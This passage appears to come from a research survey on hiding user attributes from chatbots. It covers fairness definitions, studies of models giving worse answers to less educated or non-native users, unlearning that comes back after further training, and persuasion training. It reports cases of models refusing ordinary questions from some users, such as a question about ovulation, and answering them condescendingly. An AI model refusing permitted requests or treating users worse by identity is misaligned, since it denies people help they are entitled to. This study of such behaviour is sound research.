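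Blinding only the chat model would not necessarily prevent age estimation, which relies partly on account records that a separate system can analyse without the chat model. Deleting personal details from a prompt or erasing age from the chat model's activations would leave these records in place. To blind the whole service, OpenAI would also have to stop using the records to estimate age.

Blinding the chat model could still weaken the protections. A model trained to answer people of all ages alike might ignore a line in its instructions saying that the user is 14. The operator could reduce this risk by sending rules about content, such as a ban on romantic role-play, without mentioning age. The model would then not need to estimate the user's age and would have less information for targeting them. But it could miss clear signs that the age estimate behind those rules was wrong, such as a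 supposed adult's mention of their eighth-grade homework.

### Replacing the attribute with a preference

Defenders of blinding can reply that a chatbot needs to know what kind of answer someone wants, not who they are. The baker can write "use everyday words" without revealing when she left school. Her request is also a more accurate guide than the model's guess about what a person with her education would like. It is less useful to a manipulator than her age or schooling would be, though a request such as "explain it slowly, I get confused easily" could still mark her as an easy target.

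Letting users ask for what they need works best for length, wording and format, because they can tell whether an answer suits them and request a different one. It works less well for facts that change the content of the advice. If someone who takes warfarin asks about ibuprofen, requesting short sentences would make the answer easier to read but no safer. She would have to know that warfarin matters in order to mention it, and if she knew that, she might not need to ask.

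People often don't know which facts matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which language models accurately assessed written medical scenarios. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level people reached without a model. Sayres and colleagues attribute the gap to people's difficulty supplying the necessary details.

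Stating more facts helps only up to a point. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the person to each question and had the models answer again. For each theme, they chose the facts from 14 kinds of information, using either 10 professionals' ranking of relevance to safe advice or 100 regular chatbot users' ranking of how likely they would be to mention each kind. For highly vulnerable people, safety scores rose from 3 to almost 4 out of 7, about a point below the score from a judge that had not seen the person's profile.

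Choosing different facts made no significant difference. The users' and professionals' top-five lists had an average of 4.5 facts in common for health and 3.75 for finance, so users mostly picked the right kinds of information. This is compatible with Sayres and colleagues' findings, because Kempermann's participants chose from a prepared list, whereas someone facing an empty chat window has to think of the relevant facts unaided. Kempermann's participants also reported only what they would share, and people may share less when the subject is their own debt or illness.

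Relying on what users say about themselves also puts the most work on the people who need the most adjustments. A person with a cognitive disability may find it hard to describe what helps, and a screen-reader user may have to ask for plain formatting in every new chat if the assistant keeps no memory. Saving "no tables" as a preference would avoid the repetition without recording the reason for it. But age protection can't depend on what users choose to say, since a teenager who wants adult content has a strong reason not to mention their age.

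### Asking before answering

A chatbot can take over part of the work by asking the user questions. RAISE, a system by Wu and colleagues, does this without retraining the model. Before deployment, it searches possible question sequences for each of many sample scenarios and stores the sequence that leads to the safest answers. When a user makes a request, RAISE finds similar stored scenarios and uses their sequences as a guide. After each reply, the model checks whether it has enough information to answer safely.

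The table gives average safety scores on a scale of 1 to 5 when the model asks no questions, when it asks until it judges that it has enough information, and when the stored sequences are added.

| Model | No questions | Asks until it knows enough | Also uses stored sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.83 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.13 | 4.22 | 4.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.15 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
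| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.75 | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.55 | 3.07 | 3.22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.64 | 3.06 | 3.07 |
| Average | 2.86 | 3.56 | 3.77 |

With an average of 2.7 questions, the full system achieved about three quarters of the gain from a complete profile. Most of the improvement came from asking any questions at all, and the stored sequences added little for several models. However, the users were profiles in a dataset, so the test couldn't measure how often real people would decline to discuss self-harm or give up before getting an answer.

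Sayres and colleagues at Google Research tested assistants with people who brought their own health questions. In their first study, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for several turns before answering over one that answered at once. In the second, only one of ten directly answered the assistant's questions, partly because the questions were hard to find in long replies. The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column and left the questions in the main conversation.

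In the final study, 130 people used both this assistant and an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. They rated the assistant that asked questions as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. Its first reply contained a specific question in 88% of the conversations that participants shared, compared with 8% for plain Gemini. Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns, compared with 3.3 for plain Gemini. Participants had no clear preference for which assistant to use next time, and the study can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the new layout. It also measured satisfaction, not whether anyone made a better decision about their health.

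A developer can remove old notes and guessed attributes and still let the model ask for information, because the user can see the question and refuse to answer it. Even in a chat without memories, a question about other medicines would have revealed that the baker takes warfarin. But asking doesn't help if the developer has trained the model to ignore health details in her answer. The questions can also serve the operator's interests. A lender's chatbot that asks the baker how worried she is about money could use her reply to suggest a smaller loan or to press her into signing before Friday.

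## When blinding makes treatment fairer and when it does not

Hiding user attributes makes some answers less useful, but it could still make a chatbot fairer if the model had been using those attributes to treat some people worse. Whether hiding them is enough to make the chatbot fair depends on which of two definitions of fairness is used.

Fairness through unawareness counts an algorithm as fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use a protected attribute, such as race or gender, to reach its decisions. Deleting personal details from a prompt aims at this standard. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a more demanding one, under which a decision about someone is fair only if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group:

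P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

Here, a is the person's actual group, a′ is another group, and x is everything else the decision-maker knows about them, such as their postcode. Ŷ(a′) is the decision they would have received as a member of the other group, and the equation must hold for every possible decision y. To work out Ŷ(a′), an analyst estimates the background factors the person's group didn't influence, switches the group, and recomputes everything the group influences, including their postcode.

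### How a postcode defeats unawareness

Suppose a lender never records ethnicity but uses postcodes to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. Its applicants come from two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. In each group, half have strong finances and a 5% risk of default, and half have weak finances and a 15% risk. Because of past housing discrimination, people in group B live in poorer postcodes than people in group A with the same finances.

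| Applicant | Postcode | True risk | Estimate from postcode | Estimate from postcode and group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong finances | North | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Group A, weak finances | Centre | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Group B, strong finances | Centre | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Group B, weak finances | South | 15% | 15% | 15% |

If the lender approves only applicants with an estimated risk below 8%, it lends to half of group A and nobody in group B, although both groups default equally often. This rule satisfies fairness through unawareness but fails counterfactual fairness, because a group B applicant with strong finances would have lived in North, and received the loan, had she belonged to group A. If the lender knew each applicant's group, it could tell the two kinds of Centre applicant apart and approve half of each group. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about car insurance.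 They imagine a racial group that likes red cars but drives no more dangerously than anyone else. Charging more for red cars then penalizes that group, and the unfairness arises because the insurer leaves race out of the calculation.

Consistency training uses a narrower test than Kusner and colleagues' definition. Changing "woman" to "man" in the baker's message leaves her postcode, schooling and phrasing unchanged, but their definition also requires changing whatever her gender influenced. A chatbot could answer every such pair of messages identically and still fail their definition.

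Counterfactual fairness is hard to apply to a chatbot, though. It requires a causal model of how gender or race shapes a person's life, and the simplest way to satisfy it is to use only information that the attribute doesn't influence. Few of the baker's messages would contain only such information. Counterfactual fairness can also be the wrong goal for advice. If her shop earns less because suppliers and banks have treated her worse than they would have treated a man, a lender might fairly disregard the shortfall, but an adviser who disregarded it would recommend a loan that she can't repay.

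### Worse answers to the same question

The case for blinding is clearest when a model gives someone a worse answer because of a detail irrelevant to the question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested for this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short biography of the user before each of 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, then compared the results with those for the same questions without a biography.

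One experiment used pairs of biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and the same hobbies. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
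| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's score fell by 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian user and by less than one point for the highly educated Iranian user. GPT-4's scores were almost the same for everyone. Llama's score fell with any biography, including the highly educated American's, so the extra text may have distracted it.

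In other experiments, the biographies also imitated how the person might write. All three models scored significantly lower on TruthfulQA for less educated users and for non-native speakers. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It wouldn't tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with the fishing and folk music in his biography. Among the Claude responses they checked by hand, Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of those to less educated users to be condescending, patronizing or mocking, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

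Deleting the biography would have removed these gaps by turning each prompt into the version without one. Zhang and colleagues' rewriter cut most of the identity gaps in its own tests. However, the biographies were caricatures, with lines such as "my talkin' ain't always proper", and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the results. Their study appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

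### Names and writing styles

A first name reveals less about a person than a biography does, but chatbots often have it. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) had the company's models answer 1.1 million first messages from ChatGPT conversations while varying the stored name, then used GPT-4o to compare the answers. For GPT-4o mini, the model they examined most closely, they found no statistically significant difference in quality, such as accuracy or clarity, between men's and women's names or between names associated with different races.

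They also measured how often a pair of answers fitted a harmful stereotype. Asked to suggest projects for "ECE", ChatGPT sometimes took the letters to mean education and sometimes engineering. If the name made no difference and each interpretation came up half the time, chance would give the woman the education answer and the man the engineering one in 25% of pairs, and the reverse in another 25%. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotyped rate, which gives zero in this case.

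By this measure, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 pairs of answers to randomly chosen messages. Requests for stories had the highest rates, above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for every newer model. Rates were 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, so this kind of training can shrink gaps between groups, although it widened them in Demir and colleagues' experiments with a biased reward model. The results for race are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings agreed less well with people's. The correlation was 0.86 for gender but 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and white names.

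Hiding names from ChatGPT would therefore have prevented few stereotyped answers per user, though even a small rate affects many people in a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI tested its own products on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the exact analysis. It still runs this kind of check, and its safety report on GPT-5.6 has a section on first-person fairness, meaning fairness to the person using the chatbot.

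A model's answers can be equal in quality across users and still differ in tone. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a LLaMA model gave career advice to every identity group without refusing, in answers of about 150 words, but the tone and framing varied with the user's stated identity.

Changing a user's name leaves their topics and writing style unchanged, and newer evidence suggests that style is a larger source of unequal answers. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help, at different levels of English fluency, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetoric but not their spelling mistakes. The least fluent prompts received substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones.

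Removing a stated identity may expose a different problem when the user writes in dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others made the request in African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Stating a Black identity led to more refusals and to answers further from the Wikipedia text. The dialect prompts cut refusals almost to zero and produced answers slightly closer to the text, but the content was more negative, especially on politics and religion.

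Haq and Saldías wrote one short request in each dialect, so the results may partly reflect those phrases. For example, "Yo" at the start of a message signals informality as well as dialect. Even so, a filter that deletes "I'm Black" would remove the extra refusals, but dialect speakers would still get harsher answers than other users.

### When equal treatment is the mistake

A Muslim shop worker who asks whether her employer can ban her hijab needs a model that treats a hijab differently from a baseball cap, because US law generally requires employers to accommodate hijabs but not baseball caps. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) includes a question like this in a test of whether models recognize when groups should be treated differently.

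The test has eight parts with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Four parts concern facts, such as which religious group had a stronger claim to asylum from a given country. The other four concern values, such as which of two stereotyped remarks does more harm. Wang and colleagues use two scores:

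- **Difference awareness** is the share of the first half in which the model picks the correct group.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct picks divided by that number plus the times the model wrongly singled out a group in the second half.

Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the second 1,000. Its difference awareness is 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero on difference awareness, but it would pass any test that only penalizes unequal treatment. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 only penalized unequal treatment.

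They tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested four debiasing prompts, including one that warned that using protected characteristics was illegal, on three of the larger models. The prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case, most of all on the questions about values. They also reversed correct factual answers. For example, a model that had rightly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was after the prompt was added. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models also drew distinctions where they shouldn't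 have.

Some of the "correct" answers are contestable. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to raise the share of Black or white Americans among management analysts, and readers who oppose affirmative action would reject the listed answer. Most questions are also about groups named in the question rather than the user, so the results are better evidence about instructions to ignore identity than about deleting the user's details.

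*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that the low scores may occur because models are able to identify the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment, an easier rule, when they have to find the differences and judge their importance at the same time. Prompting ten models to identify differences first and then decide raised scores on four benchmarks compared with asking for a decision at once. The relevance test in Zhang and colleagues' rewriter follows a similar order.

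### What a model assumes about a stranger

A blinded model still has to make assumptions about values and customs. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured these assumptions with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, politics and work. For 1,000 respondents, they had seven models answer 55 of the survey's questions in three conditions. In the first, the model knew nothing about the respondent. In the second, it received a profile with details such as age, education, occupation and continent. In the third, it read a conversation about careers or investments with a simulated user based on the profile.

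Accuracy is the correlation between the model's answers and the respondent's own, where 1 is a perfect match. The second measure is how often the model's answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's demographic group than the respondent's own answers were. For a random member of the same group, this happens about 50% of the time. The dialogue accuracies below are averages over the two topics.

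| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, dialogue | Closer to the group, profile | Closer to the group, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 67% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55% | 44% |
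| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28% | 20% |

Without information about the user, a model applies the same set of values to everyone. Zhong and colleagues call these values the model's default culture. Blinding therefore does little harm to users whose views match the default and more to everyone else. Switching to another company's model may not help those other users much, because the defaults of the seven models were similar, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.93.

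Models also answer factual questions less accurately when the prompt uses a measurement system other than their default, according to *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025). Reasoning step by step helps, but users whose customs differ from the default then need more computation to get the same answer.

The profile improved accuracy for five of the seven models. Llama-3.1-70B gained 0.27, but GPT-5.1 gained only 0.03, so blinding it to demographics would have lowered its accuracy only slightly on this test. The profile also moved most models' answers closer to the group's typical views. If the baker's profile reads "58, left school at 16, self-employed", the model may assume she holds the views of a typical person of that description, whatever she thinks.

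Zhong and colleagues treat this as stereotyping, though some of it is unavoidable. The best guess about a person from their demographics alone is close to the group's typical answer, and a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on their measure. The fault is in using such a guess when the person could be asked.

Dialogue reduced the pull towards the group in every model, and three of the four models also tested on 80 real conversations showed the same change. But the answers didn't necessarily move closer to the individual. Answers were less accurate with dialogue than with the profile in six models, and less accurate than with no information at all in four, including GPT-5.1. The simulated users talked about careers and investments, which reveal little about their views on religion or politics, so a longer or more personal conversation might do better.

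### Auditing a blinded model

The lender in the postcode example lent to nobody in group B, but it couldn't tell this from its own records because it never recorded anyone's group. Measuring unequal treatment means comparing outcomes between groups, which requires the attribute that blinding removes.

An auditor could try to infer the missing attribute, but errors would distort the measured gap between groups. In Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories, a model correctly identified the gender of 50% of 360 women and 89% of 697 men from their messages. Suppose an auditor guessed these users' genders equally accurately, and a chatbot gave poor answers to 20% of the women and 10% of the men. The users labelled as women would include about 180 women and 77 men, and 17% of them would have received poor answers, compared with 12% of those labelled as men. The auditor would find a gap of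 5 percentage points instead of 10.

An auditor could also overstate the gap between actual women and men if the chatbot gives worse answers to people who write in a way it associates with women, and the auditor uses the same cues to label people as women. Researchers call this setting fairness under unawareness. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), for example, addresses how to detect bias in it.

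Eloundou and colleagues assigned names to messages, so they didn't need to know any real user's gender. This method can test whether a model reacts to a name, but not whether women receive worse answers because of what they ask or how they write, since both versions of each message have the same topic and style. A rewriter that deletes names would automatically pass this test, even if women still received worse answers for those reasons.

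The attribute has to be hidden from the model, but auditors can still use it. A lender could ask a sample of customers for their gender and ethnicity, store the answers where the chatbot can't read them, and compare the quality of its replies across groups. Customers who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse, but the comparison would at least measure gaps between real users.

Some blinding techniques make it harder to audit a model for unequal treatment. Erasing demographic information from activations and training for equal answers leave users' messages intact, so an auditor can still study them alongside the replies. Rewriting messages or limiting memory can delete that evidence. If a loan applicant used a rewriter on her own device, the lender would receive only the cleaned message, and could include her in a check of its treatment of women only if she told it she is a woman.

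## Whether blinding survives further training

Further training can weaken some kinds of blinding even when nobody means to remove it, so a lender that audited its chatbot before a round of training can't assume that the result still holds afterward. Developers and their customers keep training models after release, to add skills or teach a house style, and each round changes the weights, the numbers that determine what a model computes. Blinding techniques that act outside the weights stay in place.

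### Where each protection sits

Prompt rewriting and memory limits are software around the model, so the operator can switch them off at any time without further training. The exception is a rewriter on the user's own device, which only the user can remove.

Erasure happens while the model processes its input, so whoever runs the model, whether the lender or the company it rents from, can leave the edit out.

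Consistency training changes the model's weights, so it has no separate part to switch off, but anyone who can train the model further can weaken it. The developer trains the model further with each update. Some developers also let business customers fine-tune a closed model by supplying example conversations. The customer can then use the modified copy but never receives the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge for the safety of open models.

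| Technique | Where it sits | Who can remove it | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting on the user's device | The user's software | The user | None on the rewriter, but the model may guess better from what remains |
| Rewriting by the operator, or limiting memory | The operator's software | The operator | The same |
| Erasing demographic information | An edit applied while the model runs | Whoever runs the model | The edit may no longer fit the activations |
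| Training for equal answers | The weights | The developer, customers who fine-tune, anyone with open weights | Can weaken it directly |

Further training can make a rewriter ineffective even if the rewriter itself doesn't change. Suppose the lender strips personal details from old customer messages and fine-tunes its chatbot on them, paired with replies from staff who could see each customer's age. The model can then predict the replies better by inferring age from the remaining cues, so the training rewards the guessing that the rewriter was meant to prevent.

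Further training can make an activation edit less effective. Suppose the average activations for women and men differ by 4 along one direction, and the edit removes everything along that direction. If later training rotates this difference by 30 degrees without changing its size, the old edit leaves a gap of 4 × sin 30° = 2, half the original. A linear probe could then detect gender again, and the operator would have to fit a new edit.

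### Removed or only hidden

Most of the evidence on whether removal lasts concerns facts and skills, not user attributes. In an early study, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to recognize names in text, then disabled the half of each model's neurons most strongly associated with place names. The F1 score of one model, DistilBERT, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

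After retraining, the concept reappeared in earlier layers, partly in neurons that had previously responded to similar words. An edit that covers only the layers where a probe originally found gender could therefore miss it after further training. However, the models were retrained on the same name-recognition task, which directly rewarded relearning place names. Training on unrelated data would put less pressure on the models to relearn them.

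Researchers use the term machine unlearning for training a finished model to lose specific knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for success:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is its weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. By this standard, a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights after unlearning would look no different had the true year been 1949.

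Deeb and Roger then trained unlearned models, mainly Llama 3 8B, further on data that didn't contain the facts they were testing. Accuracy on those facts returned to at least 88% of its level before unlearning for every method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact. The training could not have taught the facts, so the weights must still have held them. The questions were multiple-choice, so lucky guesses inflate the percentage a little.

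The same experiments suggest that unlearning looks more durable when researchers test it on facts they have just taught the model than when they test it on facts from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This is discouraging for blinding, because a model presumably learns most of its associations between wording and gender during pretraining.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring forgotten material back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of those authors. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored some of the forgotten names. Questions of the same form about other authors restored more than questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs, which is evidence against the usual explanation that forgotten material returns because the new data concern the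 same topic. Rewording the forgotten questions in varied ways before unlearning made the names much less likely to return.

If user attributes behave similarly, the wording of the lender's chat logs could be a risk. Counterfactual pairs often follow a template such as "I'm a woman who runs a bakery", and many customers introduce themselves in much the same way. Varying the wording of the pairs might make the effects of consistency training last longer, though invented authors are very different from real customers.

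*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such returns. It tracked the weights as fine-tuning on unrelated material brought back an erased concept, and found that they consistently moved back along the path erasure had taken, which is hard to explain as random drift.

### A harmless-training test of consistency methods

The closest test of a blinding technique is in Gupta and colleagues' comparison of four consistency methods. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to resist misleading hints, then fine-tuned both the trained and the original models for another 125 steps on ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows how often a wrong hint of the type used in training changed an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

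| Consistency method | Gemma before | Gemma after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.0% | 58.9% | 55.5% | 69.9% |
| Output | 11.6% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 49.2% |
| Activation | 24.1% | 33.0% | 23.6% | 43.4% |
| Attention | 25.7% | 36.3% | 27.4% | 42.7% |
| Answer rate | 9.1% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 19.2% |

Every model became easier to mislead after further training. The output method on Llama lost two thirds of what it had gained, but the original Llama got worse by about as much, so the trained version's lead over it stayed at about 21 percentage points. Of the eight leads measured, three grew by up to 3 points and four shrank by less than 1 point. The eighth, for the activation method on Llama, fell from 32 points to 27, which was within the margin of error.

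The fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the models more suggestible in general, with little sign that it undid the consistency training in particular. Users would still notice the change. On Llama, the model trained with the answer-rate method went from being misled on about 1 question in 24 to about 1 in 5. An auditor looking for the cause needs the comparison with the original model.

Resistance to hints outside the training set was less durable. On Gemma, the activation and attention methods lost roughly half of their small gain on these hints, even after allowing for the original model's decline. These figures are exploratory.

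The test was also short and used hints about answers instead of facts about users. The harmless data came from the same file as some of the output method's training material, which may have helped that method hold up.

*RobustDebias* (2026) trained BERT, an older kind of language model, to prefer stereotyped sentences less often, and reports that later phases of fine-tuning did little to reverse the effect, even with a dataset much larger than the original. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 means no preference for the stereotyped version of a sentence, the debiased model scored 56 for gender and 59 for race with the larger dataset, compared with 64 and 66 for ordinary training. BERT doesn't converse with users, so these scores measure stereotyping in text and can't show whether a chatbot would keep treating its users alike.

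### How ordinary data can undo blinding

Replies that differ by age in the training data are enough to make a lender's chatbot treat older customers differently, even if no one at the lender wants it to.

Suppose the lender fine-tunes the model on 2,000 past chats, half with customers over 50 and half with younger ones. Its staff suggested a phone call to 60% of the older customers and 20% of the younger ones. Fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the reply in the data.

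A model that ignores age minimizes its loss by giving "suggest a call" a probability of 40% for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.673. A model that uses age can give it 60% for older customers and 20% for younger ones, with losses of 0.673 and 0.500, an average of 0.587. Using age lowers the average loss by 0.086 per chat. This reduction equals the mutual information between age and the reply, which Deeb and Roger use to define removal.

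Training therefore pushes the model to use any attribute that helps at all to predict the replies. The staff may have had good reasons for their replies. Perhaps more of the older customers asked for a call. If they asked in writing, the model can learn to respond to the request, and knowing their age improves its predictions less. If they asked by phone, age may be the best predictor in the data.

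Fine-tuning on chats from a personalized assistant seems especially likely to weaken blinding, because the assistant's replies already follow each user's stored profile. If the profile is in the prompt, this is nearly the reverse of consistency training, since each example trains the model to let the profile change the answer. Reinforcement learning on users' approval could strengthen this effect, as it widened the differences between groups in Demir and colleagues' experiments.

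The lender could remove the push by adding a copy of each chat with the customer's stated age changed and the reply kept the same. Each reply would then appear equally often with both ages, so the stated age would not help predict the reply. The lender would have to leave out chats in which age was relevant, such as questions about pensions. Swapping the stated age would also leave in place any hints about age in the customer's writing.

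### More durable removal

The most durable way so far to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text after filtering out documents about hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training intended to restore the knowledge, over ten times more than models protected after pretraining, and performed as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms.

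*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving viral proteins out of the pretraining data made models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was larger in bigger models.

Filtering is a poor fit for blinding, however. The filtered language models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, and a chatbot usually learns a user's age or gender from the prompt. Filtering seems to work for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it fails for general tendencies such as toxicity, because models trained without toxic text weren't consistently harder to turn toxic. Treating women and men differently is a tendency of this kind, and most writing contains clues to the writer's gender.

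A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen subjects, stopped the filtered models from using information in the prompt, which is closer to what blinding requires. But none of the defences tested withstood further training combined with information in the prompt.

Another option is distillation into a fresh model, which means training a new model with random weights to copy an existing model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model that knew English and Korean until its outputs matched those of a model that had never learned Korean. It still relearned Korean much faster than the model it imitated learned it. When they instead trained a model with random weights to copy the same outputs, it learned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

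The output version of consistency training resembles the first of these cases, because it changes a model's answers but leaves most of its internal mechanisms in place. Gupta and colleagues found that the same attention heads still carried hints after training. Some of these mechanisms might not transfer if the trained model is distilled into a new one.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it through distillation. The damaged weights are

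θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise and α sets how much of the old model to replace. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts afresh. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

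Developers already distil large models into cheaper ones, so they could add this step at little extra cost. But a copy learns whatever the original still does. If the original uses the baker's gender to find grants for women who own businesses, the copy has to learn to recognize her gender too. Distillation could at most avoid passing on the tendency to use gender where it is irrelevant, and separating relevant from irrelevant uses of gender is far harder than separating English from Korean.

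### Training for persuasion instead

Even if blinding were permanent, a lender could still train its chatbot to sell. In the UK persuasion experiments, using a reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points for two open models, while personal information increased it by an average of 0.43 points across all the models.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) also found a gain from persuasion training. In the experiment, 835 people in the United States read texts on ten political questions and rated their agreement before and after each text. The texts came from GPT-4 or from versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at successive stages of training, and a control group read neutral texts.

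| Source of the text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama, before persuasion training | 0.103 |
| Llama, after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama, after a further stage of preference training | 0.185 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the change by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. The increase was largest among people who had agreed least at the start. Adding preference training made no significant difference, but it used the same collection of arguments, so the model may have had little new to learn from them.

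All the models' texts were tailored to the reader's age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment, politics and a personal value the reader had described, but GPT-4's did no better than the neutral text. The experiment had no untailored version of each text, so it can't measure what the personal details contributed. GPT-4 is also an old model. The Llama model had been trained on conspiracy websites before it learned to persuade, so an ordinary chatbot might gain more or less from the same arguments.

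But both versions of Llama had the same details about their readers, so personal information can't explain the difference between them. A lender that lost access to the baker's age could still train its chatbot on its most successful sales conversations, and this would not count as a failure under the protections described here.
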